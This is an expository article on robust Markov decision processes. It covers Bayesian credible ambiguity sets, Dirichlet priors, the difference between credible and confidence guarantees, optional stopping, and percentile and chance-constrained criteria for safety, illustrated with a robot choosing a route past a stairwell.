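# Bayesian credible ambiguity sets and percentile criteria for safety in robust Markov decision processes

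## Background: planning with transition probabilities learned from data

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which an agent acts step by step and the result of each action is partly random. Researchers use MDPs in robotics, medical treatment and resource management, and they are the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Planning in an MDP requires its transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A planner rarely knows these exactly and usually estimates them from a finite log of past transitions, so a policy that looks safe under the estimated probabilities may be unsafe under the true ones.

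Bayesian credible ambiguity sets and percentile criteria both allow for error in transition probabilities learned from data. Both start with a probability distribution over the transition models that are plausible given the data. With a credible ambiguity set, the planner collects models that together hold most of the probability and plans for the worst of them. With a percentile criterion, the planner looks for the policy that guarantees the highest return, or level of safety, in all but a small fraction of the models.

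### Markov decision processes

An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each transition and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over next states. That distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may depend on the whole history and may randomise. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that an ordinary MDP with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

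Take a robot that has to get from a corridor to its charging dock past an open stairwell. It is in the corridor, at the dock or at the bottom of the stairs, and the run ends in either of the last two. "Fallen" is the unsafe state. Reaching the dock earns 100 and nothing else earns anything. In the corridor the robot can cut across the landing or keep to the wall:

| Action | Still in corridor | Fallen | Dock |
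|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Keep to the wall | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The discounted return of a policy is the average, over runs, of the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. A robot that always cuts across earns 100 immediately with probability 0.5 and is back where it started one step later with probability 0.3. If γ is 0.9, its return v satisfies v = 0.5 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.3 × v, which gives v ≈ 68.5. This is a simple case of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The same calculation for keeping to the wall gives 67.6, so cutting across is slightly better.

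The probability of ever reaching the unsafe state obeys a similar equation, but without rewards or discounting and with the value of the unsafe state set to 1 (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). A robot that always cuts across falls with probability 0.2/0.7, about 0.29, and one that keeps to the wall falls with probability 0.05/0.3, about 0.17. Cutting across has the better return but is considerably more dangerous, which is why safety requirements often separately limit the probability of reaching the unsafe state.

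A shield enforces such a limit during learning by blocking actions whose risk of breaking the requirement is too high. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows an action if the agent could still stay safe for a set number of steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action meets this condition, the shield allows only those nearly as safe as the safest one. With two steps and θ = 0.1, the robot's shield would block cutting across (risk 0.215, even if the robot then kept to the wall) and allow keeping to the wall (risk 0.085).

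### Chance within a run and ignorance of the model

The figure of 0.29 describes how runs vary when the transition probabilities are exactly those in the table. This variation is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains however much data we collect. More data does reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true probabilities. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that a plain MDP captures aleatoric uncertainty well but has no robust way of accounting for epistemic uncertainty.

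Both kinds of uncertainty are expressed as probabilities, and they are easy to confuse. "The robot falls with probability at most 0.3" describes how often runs end in a fall. In "With probability 0.95, the robot's chance of falling is at most 0.3", the 0.95 describes uncertainty about which model is true. If the true model lies in the remaining 5 per cent, the chance of falling is above 0.3 on every run, even if a hundred robots use the same floor. Repeating the task averages out chance differences between runs but doesn't reduce the error from a wrong model.

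*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state example in which the mean return depends on whether an unknown transition probability stays fixed or is redrawn at every step. An agent earns 1 for each step it begins in a starting state, where it remains with an unknown probability X, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the mean return is about 2.56 if X keeps one value for the whole run and 1.82 if X is redrawn at every step. The fixed case has the higher mean because an X near 1 produces very long stays, which redrawing would break up. The fixed case also describes an unknown but stable environment, such as the stairwell landing, which has a definite slipperiness that the robot's owner does not know.

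### Robust MDPs and the robust Bellman update

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with a set of models, called an ambiguity set or, in many papers, an uncertainty set. The planner judges each policy by its return under the worst model in the set. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) uses a common choice of set, the L1 ball. For each state and action, the ball contains all distributions whose absolute differences from an estimated distribution add up to at most some radius ψ.

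Suppose the robot's table contains observed frequencies. In ten attempts at cutting across, the robot ended up in the corridor three times, fell twice and reached the dock five times. It kept to the wall in another 260 attempts. We pick the radius ψ by hand, using 0.2 for cutting across and 0.04 for keeping to the wall. A credible region is one principled way to set these radii.

The robust Bellman update computes a new value for each state from the current values, taking the best action against the worst distribution:

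new v(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s,a), of Σ p(s′) · [r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here P(s,a) is the ambiguity set for state s and action a, and s′ runs over the next states. With an initial guess of 60 for the value of the corridor, the three outcomes are worth 0 for falling, 0.9 × 60 = 54 for staying in the corridor and 100 for reaching the dock. For an L1 ball, the worst distribution is found by sorting the outcomes by value and moving ψ/2 of probability from the most valuable outcomes to the least valuable one.

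- Cutting across: 0.1 moves from dock to fallen, which leaves (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) in the order of the table. The worst-case value is 0.30 × 54 + 0.40 × 100 = 56.2.
- Keeping to the wall: 0.02 moves, which leaves (0.70, 0.07, 0.23), and the worst-case value is 37.8 + 23 = 60.8.

The new value of the corridor is 60.8, attained by keeping to the wall. With the point estimates, the same update gives 66.2 for cutting across and 62.8 for keeping to the wall, so the robot would cut across instead. The more rewarding action has only ten observations, so its ambiguity set is wide, which lowers its worst-case value. After further updates the corridor's value settles at 62.2, and the robot still keeps to the wall. Its worst-case probability of ever falling is 0.23 there, compared with 0.43 for cutting across.

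### Why rectangular sets are tractable

The update treated the two actions separately, each with its own worst distribution. This is legitimate when the ambiguity set is rectangular, that is, when it contains every combination of the distributions allowed for the individual states and actions. (Some authors also study a weaker version, with independence across states only.)

Grand-Clément explains why independence helps by imagining an adversary who picks the model. For a fixed policy, the adversary chooses the distribution in each state that makes future values as low as possible, and rectangularity ensures that these local choices together form a model in the set. The adversary is therefore solving an ordinary MDP whose actions are distributions. Each robust update also shrinks the largest error in the values by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates converge to the correct values from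 any starting guess. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, reduce the time for one update with L1 sets to quasi-linear, which is hardly more than the time needed to read the input.

Without independence, the worst distribution in one state may rule out the worst distribution in another. The adversary must then choose the distributions jointly, and the return depends on products of the probabilities along a path, so the problem cannot be solved one state at a time. Even computing the worst-case return of a single given policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from earlier work by Joel Goh and coauthors, uses towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller moves at random along the roads and earns 1 at each visit to a home town. The ambiguity set contains every assignment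 of probabilities to the roads in which the probabilities into each town sum to one, as do those out of it, so the distribution in one town constrains those in the others. The worst model keeps the traveller away from home for as long as possible. With n towns, the traveller takes at most n steps on average to get back home, and the worst-case return equals its lowest possible value, 1/(1 − γⁿ), exactly when some tour visits every town once before coming home. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem, so computing the worst-case return is at least as hard.

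Calling rectangular sets tractable requires a qualification about the discount factor. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, shows that for rectangular sets defined by linear inequalities, evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time, as does finding the best policy when the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy would settle a long-standing open question about parity games, a class of infinite two-player games.

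Rectangularity can also lower the return an agent can guarantee, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which the agent returns to the start. There are only two possible models, and they differ in which action is the good one. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin every time guarantees itself a return of 2.37, while one that tosses once and remembers where the action led guarantees 4.29. A rectangular set containing both models must also include the model in which both actions lead to the bad state, so the guarantee drops to zero. Real transition probabilities often share causes in this way (a wet floor would make both of the robot's routes worse), and a rectangular set discards that knowledge to make the problem solvable.

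### Dirichlet priors and pseudo-counts

A Bayesian planner puts a prior distribution on the transition probabilities to express how plausible each model is. The standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. For k possible next states, it has k positive parameters α₁, …, αₖ, and its density at (p₁, …, pₖ) is proportional to p₁^(α₁ − 1) × ⋯ × pₖ^(αₖ − 1).

A Dirichlet prior is appealing because updating it only requires adding the observed transition counts to its parameters αᵢ. If the log contains nᵢ transitions to each state i, its probability is proportional to the product of each pᵢ raised to the power nᵢ. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the prior density, so the exponents add and the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters αᵢ + nᵢ.

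Petrik and Russell use the prior (1, 1, 1), which is uniform over all distributions on three states, and counts of 3, 2 and 5, the same as the robot's counts for cutting across. The posterior is Dirichlet(4, 3, 6). Its parameters sum to 13, so its mean is (4/13, 3/13, 6/13), or about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). Each component has a Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet, whose parameters are that component's Dirichlet parameter and the sum of the others. The chance of falling on one attempt therefore has a Beta(3, 10) distribution, with mean 0.23 and standard deviation 0.11.

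This posterior is wide. It gives a probability of about 0.25 that the chance of falling is above 0.3, and the hand-picked L1 ball of radius 0.2 excluded all such models. If the robot always cuts across, the probability that it eventually ends up at the bottom of the stairs is the chance of falling divided by the combined chance of falling or docking. Under this posterior, that ratio follows a Beta(3, 6) distribution, which has a mean of one third. Given the prior and ten observations, there is a 14 per cent chance that the ratio exceeds one half, meaning that the robot is more likely to fall than to arrive.

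The prior parameters are called pseudo-counts because each acts like a number of transitions already observed. If α₀ is their sum and n the number of real observations, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequencies, with weights α₀/(α₀ + n) and n/(α₀ + n). For the robot these are 3/13 and 10/13. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) list this reduced influence of small samples as an advantage of the approach, since it keeps a few unlucky data points from moving the estimate far from the truth. Point estimates can also use pseudo-counts. Brorholt and colleagues give every possible next state the same prior weight w and take the posterior mode. With w = 1 this gives the raw frequencies, and with w = 2 it happens to give 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13 again.

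The total α₀ matters as much as the proportions. Suppose an engineer is confident that the landing is safe and chooses the prior (18, 2, 80), which sets the chance of falling at 2 per cent and counts as much as a hundred observations. After two falls in ten real attempts, the posterior mean for falling rises only to 4/110, or 3.6 per cent.

Planners normally give each state-action pair its own Dirichlet distribution, independent of the others. This matches the structure of a rectangular set, and Benyamine and colleagues note that independence across states is already enough to make the range of possible models rectangular in the weaker sense. Because the distributions are independent, ten attempts at cutting across do not change the robot's beliefs about the wall, no matter how wet the floor turned out to be.

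## What credible and confidence guarantees each promise

After two falls in ten attempts at cutting across, the robot's chance of falling on one attempt has a Beta(3, 10) posterior, and 95 per cent of that posterior lies below 0.44. The exact binomial method uses no prior and gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.51 from the same ten attempts. If the chance of falling were 0.51, two or fewer falls in ten would have a probability of 0.05. The prior accounts for the difference in value between these 95 per cent bounds, but they also carry different guarantees.

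### The two guarantees and their quantifiers

Petrik and Russell define the Bayesian guarantee for the return of a policy. Write P* for the true transition model, D for the dataset, ρ(π, P*) for the true return of policy π and ρ̃(π) for an estimate of it computed from D. The estimate is a safe return estimate with probability 1 − δ if

Pr over P* [ ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π, P*) | D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The dataset is the one in hand, and the probability ranges over models, weighted by the posterior. The frequentist guarantee swaps the two roles:

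for every P*: Pr over D [ ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π, P*) | P* ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A confidence guarantee fixes the model and takes the probability over the datasets that model could have produced. Because the true model is unknown, the guarantee must hold for every P*, so a procedure has to reach a probability of at least 1 − δ even under implausible models.

The policy usually comes from the same data as the bound, so it also changes from dataset to dataset. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, therefore state the frequentist guarantee for a pair of algorithms, F to choose the policy and G to report the bound: Pr over D [ ρ(F(D), P*) ≥ G(D) ] ≥ 1 − δ. The 1 − δ is the pair's success rate across datasets. Under a fixed model, the bound from any one dataset either holds for its policy or doesn't, so 1 − δ isn't the probability that this particular bound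 holds. The guarantee requires no prior, but Behzadian and colleagues add that without a good prior the frequentist approach may need an excessive amount of data to give a useful bound.

A more general pair of definitions comes from Gupta, in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. A decision x has to satisfy a constraint g(θ, x) ≤ 0 that depends on an unknown parameter θ. (For the robot, x would be a policy, θ the transition probabilities, and the constraint might require the chance of ever falling to be at most 0.3.) The planner computes an ambiguity set from the data S and admits only the decisions that satisfy the constraint for every θ in the set. If X(S) denotes the admitted decisions, the definitions are:

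- Frequentist feasibility: for every θ*, Pr over S [ g(θ*, x) ≤ 0 for all x in X(S) | θ* ] ≥ 1 − ε.
- Posterior feasibility: for every S and every x in X(S), Pr over θ [ g(θ, x) ≤ 0 | S ] ≥ 1 − ε.

The two definitions swap which quantity is random and which is fixed, and they also put "for all x" in different places. The frequentist definition puts it inside the probability, so one bad admitted decision is enough to make a dataset count as a failure. Because the posterior definition puts it outside, each admitted decision is safe under most models, but different decisions may be unsafe under different models. This is part of the reason a smaller ambiguity set can suffice.

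This weaker form depends on how the policy is chosen. Suppose twenty admitted policies each fail in a different 5 per cent of the models. Each satisfies the posterior guarantee, but somebody with extra knowledge of the true model could still pick the one that fails. Gupta proves that the guarantee carries over to the decision actually taken, on average over models and datasets, if that decision is independent of θ given S. A solver that uses only S meets this condition. A planner who uses a separate hold-out dataset to choose among several equally good solutions may not, since the hold-out data also depend on θ. This mistake is easy to make because machine learning normally treats a hold-out set as a precaution. The planner can avoid it by including those data in the posterior first.

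### The inventory manager

Gupta explains the two probabilities using the example of an inventory manager who stocks many similar products. Each product has its own unknown demand distribution, but she knows from experience what demand is typical, say 10 to 20 units a month. Her prior accurately describes how the distributions vary across products, so they behave like independent draws from it. For each product, she builds an ambiguity set from the sales history and uses it to choose a stock level meant to keep the chance of running out below a limit. She fails on a product if its true chance of running out is above that limit.

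The frequentist guarantee concerns products with the same demand distribution. Their sales histories differ by chance, so a retailer stocks them differently, and across many such products she should fail on at most a fraction ε. The posterior guarantee concerns products with the same sales history. She stocks these identically, but their true demand distributions differ, and across many of them she should again fail on at most a fraction ε.

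She can't assemble either group in practice, because hardly any two products have identical demand distributions or identical sales histories. Gupta therefore writes that both guarantees arguably have "limited relevance". They are useful to the extent that θ* or S captures what is specific about the product. The posterior guarantee has a practical advantage here, because the manager can see the sales history but never the demand distribution. However, this advantage depends on her prior being right, whereas the frequentist guarantee would hold even if her prior were wrong.

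The group she does have is her whole stock, with its different products and histories. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, call the success rate over such a group labwise coverage, after a laboratory that studies many phenomena and wants most of its published intervals to be right. They regard this as the rate that matters in practice. If a confidence interval has 95 per cent coverage at every parameter value, its labwise coverage is also 95 per cent, however the true values vary between studies. A 95 per cent credible interval has the same labwise coverage if the prior matches how the true values vary.

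### Coverage averaged over the prior

The claim about credible intervals follows from counting the same successes in two orders. Let f(P) be the prior density of model P and C(P) the coverage of some bound when P is true. Let B(D) be the posterior probability that the bound computed from D is correct, and m(D) the overall probability of seeing D, which is Pr(D | P) averaged over the prior. Now draw a model from the prior, draw a dataset from the model and check whether the bound is correct. Bayes' rule gives Pr(D | P) f(P) = m(D) f(P | D), so one can add up the successes model by model or dataset by dataset and get the same total:

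∫ C(P) f(P) dP = Σ over D of m(D) B(D).

If the bound has posterior probability 0.95 for every dataset, the right-hand side is 0.95, so the average coverage on the left is also 0.95. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) prove this for event-counting experiments in particle physics by exchanging a sum and an integral.

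The identity fixes only the average coverage. For the robot, a uniform prior over the probabilities of the three states gives the chance of falling a Beta(1, 2) prior, and after x falls in ten attempts the posterior is Beta(1 + x, 12 − x). The table compares the coverage of this posterior's 95 per cent upper bound with that of the exact binomial bound. Each entry is the binomial probability of getting a fall count for which the bound is at or above the true chance of falling.

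| True chance of falling | Coverage of credible bound (%) | Coverage of exact confidence bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| 0.50 | 94.5 | 98.9 |
| 0.70 | 85.0 | 95.3 |
| 0.90 | 73.6 | 98.7 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 98.4 |

When the true probability of a fall is 0.98, the credible bound is never correct, because even ten falls in ten attempts leave a Beta(11, 2) posterior with 95 per cent of its mass below 0.97. Coverage averaged over the prior is still exactly 95 per cent, because the prior gives a probability of only 1 per cent to values above 0.9 and 39 per cent to values below 0.22, where the bound always holds. This is unfortunate for a safety claim, since surplus coverage on safe landings makes up for missing coverage on dangerous ones. The exact bound's coverage never drops below 95 per cent, but it is often higher because falls are counted in whole numbers,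 which makes coverage change in jumps. Heinrich and colleagues note that with count data, a method that never falls short of its target coverage must exceed it for some values.

They also doubt that the average matters much in practice. With a flat prior on an event rate that has no upper limit, enormous rates dominate the average, while the physicists care about small ones. They mention that in some problems 95 per cent credible intervals have zero coverage for some parameter values. The last row of the table is an example, under a prior that most people would call uninformative.

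A prior can make intervals more precise. Gustafson and Greenland simulated 500,000 studies in which most true effects were close to zero and a few were large. Standard confidence intervals contained the true value 95.0 per cent of the time, as did credible intervals that used the true distribution of effects as the prior. The credible intervals had an average length of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for the confidence intervals. No real laboratory knows this distribution exactly, and a prior narrower than the true distribution can reduce coverage across a laboratory's studies below the stated level.

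A simulation that draws its true values from a plausible range can hide the kind of shortfall shown in the table. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes a check for this. The first round used 1,000 synthetic datasets, each with a different true value, and about 5 per cent of the 95 per cent intervals missed. The second round took 20 of the true values that had produced a miss and generated 1,000 new datasets for each. For each value, between 37 and 54 of the 1,000 intervals missed, so the method was well calibrated at each of these values as well as on average. This is a fairly demanding test because every value had already produced a miss. The robot's bound would fail it, because a true value of 0.9 would produce about 264 misses per thousand.

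Credible and confidence guarantees differ less as the sample grows. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review, cites a 1966 result by the statistician John Hartigan that, for a single parameter, the coverage of a standard credible interval differs from its stated level by less than a/n, where n is the sample size and a is a constant. This difference is small for an action that the robot has tried thousands of times. But the result guarantees little for actions with only a handful of trials, where ambiguity sets matter most.

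### Stopping early and collecting data adaptively

So far, the plan was for the robot to make exactly ten attempts. Suppose its owner had instead planned to stop at the second fall, which happened to come on the tenth attempt. The results are the same, but the exact confidence bound falls from 0.51 to 0.43, because confidence bounds depend on which datasets could have occurred, and the new plan changes that. The credible bound is 0.44 under both plans.

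The stopping rule doesn't change the posterior because it cancels out. The probability of a log is the product of the transition probabilities of the observed moves and the probabilities with which the owner or the agent chose each action and decided to continue. If those choices depended only on what the log already showed, their probabilities are the same for every model and drop out of Bayes' rule. This also holds for a learning agent that gives up on an action after some early falls. It doesn't hold if a technician ends the trial because the floor looks wet and leaves that reason out of the log, since the decision then carries information about the model that the posterior lacks.

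Confidence bounds for a fixed sample size have no such protection. Suppose the true chance of falling is 0.3 and the owner wants to show that it is lower. If he computes the exact 95 per cent upper bound once, after 30 attempts, it is below 0.3 with probability 0.03. If he recomputes it after every attempt and stops as soon as it is below 0.3, he succeeds within 30 attempts with probability 0.11. With no limit on attempts, he is certain to succeed eventually. Reinforcement learning creates the same problem without any intent to mislead, because the number of times an agent tries an action depends on how earlier tries went. The frequentist error bound that Petrik and Russell prove for their L1 sets treats the number of samples for each state and action as fixed, so data from a learning agent require a stronger bound.

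The Bayesian advantage depends on the prior. Suppose the same experiment is repeated with the credible bound, again with a true chance of 0.3. A single look after 30 attempts gives a false bound with probability 0.03, as before. Looking after every attempt raises this to 0.18, which is higher than for the exact bound. A Bayesian can reply that 0.3 is only one possible value, and that over many landings drawn from the prior the bound is still correct 95 per cent of the time, whatever the stopping rule. This follows from the identity above, which also holds for the dataset at the moment of stopping. But the reply will satisfy only those who think that landings vary as the prior describes.

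In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) make this objection to claims that stopping rules never matter in Bayesian statistics. They repeated an earlier simulation of Bayesian hypothesis tests that sampled until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 or there were 25 observations. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the stated odds matched the observed frequencies, with or without early stopping. They then fixed the effect at one plausible value, a fertiliser that raises the average height of wheat from 100 to 130 centimetres. The stated odds were now slightly off with a fixed sample size and badly off with early stopping, where they were on average higher than the true odds. They simulated tests rather than bounds, but the robot's figures of 0.03 and 0.18 follow the same pattern.

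De Heide and Grünwald also suggest testing whether people believe their priors by offering them a bet. Harold Jeffreys' popular default prior for the bias of a coin makes extreme biases about ten times as probable as nearly fair coins. Anyone who believed it should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the bias is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 and loses a dollar if it is between 0.49 and 0.51. They asked several Bayesians who use this prior, and most declined. Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule. A Dirichlet prior with pseudo-counts chosen in advance avoids that problem but can still fail the betting test. For example, the uniform prior puts the probability that the robot falls on more than three attempts in ten at 0.49, so an owner who would refuse a roughly even bet on that doesn't believe the prior.

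The frequentist remedy for repeated looks is a confidence sequence, which Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define as a series of confidence intervals that is valid uniformly over an unbounded time horizon. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the change lies in where the quantifier stands. If Cₙ is the interval after n observations, ordinary intervals satisfy the first line and a confidence sequence satisfies the second:

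- for every n: Pr [ θ is in Cₙ ] ≥ 1 − α
- Pr [ θ is in Cₙ for every n ] ≥ 1 − α

Since all the intervals are correct together with probability 1 − α, the owner may look as often as he likes and stop at any time. *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) traces the idea to Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967.

One way to build such a sequence uses a prior, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it. For each candidate chance of falling p, the owner computes the probability of the data averaged over the prior, divided by their probability under p. If p is the true value, this ratio starts at 1 and is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current one. A martingale that starts at 1 and cannot become negative has a probability of at most 1/20 of ever reaching 20. The owner can therefore discard every p whose ratio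 has reached 20, and he will wrongly discard the true value with probability at most 0.05, whatever it is and whenever he stops. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the prior density at p divided by the posterior density, so he keeps the values whose posterior density is still more than a twentieth of their prior density. After two falls in ten attempts, these values run from 0.01 to 0.63. The exact two-sided interval for a fixed sample of ten runs from 0.03 to 0.56, so allowing him to stop at any time widens the interval at both ends. A badly chosen prior would widen it further, but the probability of wrongly discarding the true value would still be at most 0.05.

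## The percentile criterion and chance constraints on safety

A posterior guarantee bounds the return of a policy that somebody has already chosen. The percentile criterion makes that bound the planning objective. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study how to choose a policy π and a number y so as to

maximise y, subject to Pr over P [ ρ(π, P) ≥ y | D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

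For a fixed policy, the largest y that satisfies the constraint is the δ-quantile of the policy's return under the posterior, also called its value at risk (VaR). The criterion therefore picks the policy with the highest VaR. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that VaR usually describes the spread of outcomes under a known model. Here ρ(π, P) is an average over runs, so its VaR reflects only uncertainty about the model.

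In 260 attempts at keeping to the wall, the robot stayed in the corridor 182 times, fell 13 times and docked 65 times. With the uniform prior, the posterior for that route is Dirichlet(183, 14, 66), and the posterior for cutting across is Dirichlet(4, 3, 6). The posterior mean returns are close, at 67 for the wall and 64 for cutting across, but the 5 per cent quantiles are about 60 and 38. If the robot must always take the same route, the wall is the best choice under the criterion with δ = 0.05, with a guaranteed return of about 60.

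Model error can matter even with a lot of data. Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, describes an MDP with 64 states built from a clothing retailer's records of 1.7 million customers. Across 250 sub-samples of 657,000 observations each, the estimated average value had a standard deviation of $2. Optimising over policies adds an upward bias, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even if each is right on average. A posterior quantile avoids this bias if the prior is right and the planner chooses the policy from the data D alone.

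### Why the best policy is hard to find

Suppose the planner represents the posterior by 100 equally likely models. With δ = 0.05, a policy may fall short of y in any five of them, and there are about 75 million ways to choose the five. Different policies do badly in different models, so the planner can't choose the five in advance. Delage and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty, and Mannor adds that it stays NP-hard when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain.

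Exact methods exist for a finite list of models. They use mixed-integer programs, in which yes-or-no variables encode the policy and continuous variables represent its values under each model. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, apply VaR to relief for slow-onset disasters, with both costs and transition probabilities uncertain. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) reports that, as of 2021, exact methods could handle only small MDPs. For larger problems, robust MDPs are usually used to approximate a solution.

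### The case of Gaussian rewards

The problem becomes easy when the transition probabilities are known and the rewards have a Gaussian posterior. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of x(s,a) times the reward r(s,a), so it is linear in the uncertain rewards and is itself Gaussian. If μ is the vector of mean rewards and Θ their covariance matrix, the δ-quantile of the return is

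xᵀμ − z √(xᵀΘx),

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The visit counts x obey linear constraints, because the visits to each state must match the flow into it. For δ up to 0.5, maximising this expression under those constraints is a second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Leaving out the square root gives the ordinary MDP.

The square root term favours diversification. Suppose a single state has two actions whose uncertain rewards are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and let γ = 0.9, so that the discounted number of steps is 10. Always choosing the same action gives a mean return of 10 with a standard deviation of 5, so the 5 per cent quantile is 1.8. Choosing by a fair coin toss at each step keeps the mean at 10 but cuts the standard deviation to 3.5 and raises the quantile to 4.2. Randomising is never necessary in an ordinary MDP,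 but under the percentile criterion it can protect against being wrong about one action.

Mannor's machine-replacement experiment applies the Gaussian method to a machine with 50 states of wear, which an operator can keep running or repair. Running it usually costs almost nothing. Most repairs have a mean cost of 130 and a variance of 1, but one of the large costs has a variance of 20, and another has a mean of 100 and a variance of 800. A planner who looks only at means prefers the option with a mean of 100, but the 99th percentile of its cost is 166, compared with 132 for an ordinary repair.

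The experiment compares histograms of discounted cost for a policy planned on mean costs, a robust policy and the percentile policy. The comparison is a useful illustration but weak evidence, because if the simulated costs follow the distributions used for planning, the percentile policy is bound to have the best guarantee at the level it was optimised for.

### A second-order approximation for Dirichlet transitions

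Uncertain transition probabilities are harder because the return isn't linear in them. For a fixed policy, the vector of state values is V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P is the transition matrix and R holds the expected rewards. Write P̂ for the posterior mean of P, X̂ for (I − γP̂)⁻¹ and V̂ for X̂R, the values under the mean model. With P̃ = P − P̂, the values expand as

V = V̂ + γ X̂P̃V̂ + γ² X̂P̃X̂P̃V̂ + …

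The first-order term averages to zero under the posterior, and the average of the second-order term depends only on posterior covariances, which are known for a Dirichlet distribution. Delage and Mannor drop the higher-order terms and choose the policy that maximises F, the resulting approximation to the posterior mean return. F is easy to evaluate but not convex in the policy, so finding the maximum requires a global search. According to Mannor, the practical limit with 2007 solvers was about 1,000 states.

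Their theorem shows that, for δ up to 0.5, the policy that maximises F is within O(1/√(δN*)) of the best under the percentile criterion, where N* is the smallest number of observed transitions for any state and action. This holds even though F doesn't contain δ, because the posterior standard deviation of a return shrinks as 1/√N*, and by Chebyshev's inequality a δ-quantile lies at most about 1/√δ standard deviations below the mean. With enough data, a policy with nearly the best mean must therefore also have nearly the best quantile.

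With little data, the approximation may not favour the policy with the better quantile. Suppose the robot's prior has almost no pseudo-counts, so that the posteriors are close to Dirichlet(3, 2, 5) and Dirichlet(182, 13, 65). F is then 68.2 for cutting across and 67.4 for the wall, so the approximation favours cutting across, even though the 5 per cent quantile is about 40 for cutting across and 61 for the wall. N* is only 10 here, and one rarely tried action anywhere in the MDP is enough to make it small, even if no sensible policy would use that action. The approximation is therefore least reliable when data are scarce, which is also when a proper quantile matters most for a safety claim.

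### Limiting the probability of an accident

For safety, replace the return with q(π, P), the probability that the policy ever reaches an unsafe state if P is the true model. The requirement becomes a chance constraint with two limits:

Pr over P [ q(π, P) ≤ p | D ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The limit p caps how often runs end in an accident, and δ caps the share of the posterior under which accidents exceed that limit. A planner can maximise the return subject to this constraint, or fix δ and look for the policy with the lowest p.

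As before, q has a Beta(3, 6) posterior if the robot always cuts across and a Beta(14, 66) posterior if it keeps to the wall. The table gives the posterior probability that each route meets a given p.

| Limit p on the chance of ever falling | Cutting across | Keeping to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.996 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | above 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |

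At δ = 0.05, the lowest limit the wall route can meet is 0.25, compared with 0.60 for cutting across. An owner who insists on p = 0.20 must reject both routes unless he accepts a posterior probability of 0.74 instead of 0.95.

In a larger MDP, a planner can check a given policy by drawing models from the posterior, solving the linear equations for q in each, and counting how many give a q above p. If more than 5 per cent of the posterior violated the limit, the probability that 59 independent draws would all satisfy it would be below 0.05. Checking one policy therefore takes little computation, and the difficulty is in searching over policies.

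Averaging q over the posterior gives an accident probability of 0.33 for cutting across and 0.175 for the wall. This is the right probability for one future run, given the prior and the data. On this average, the wall meets a limit of 0.20, but it fails the chance constraint with the same limit and δ = 0.05.

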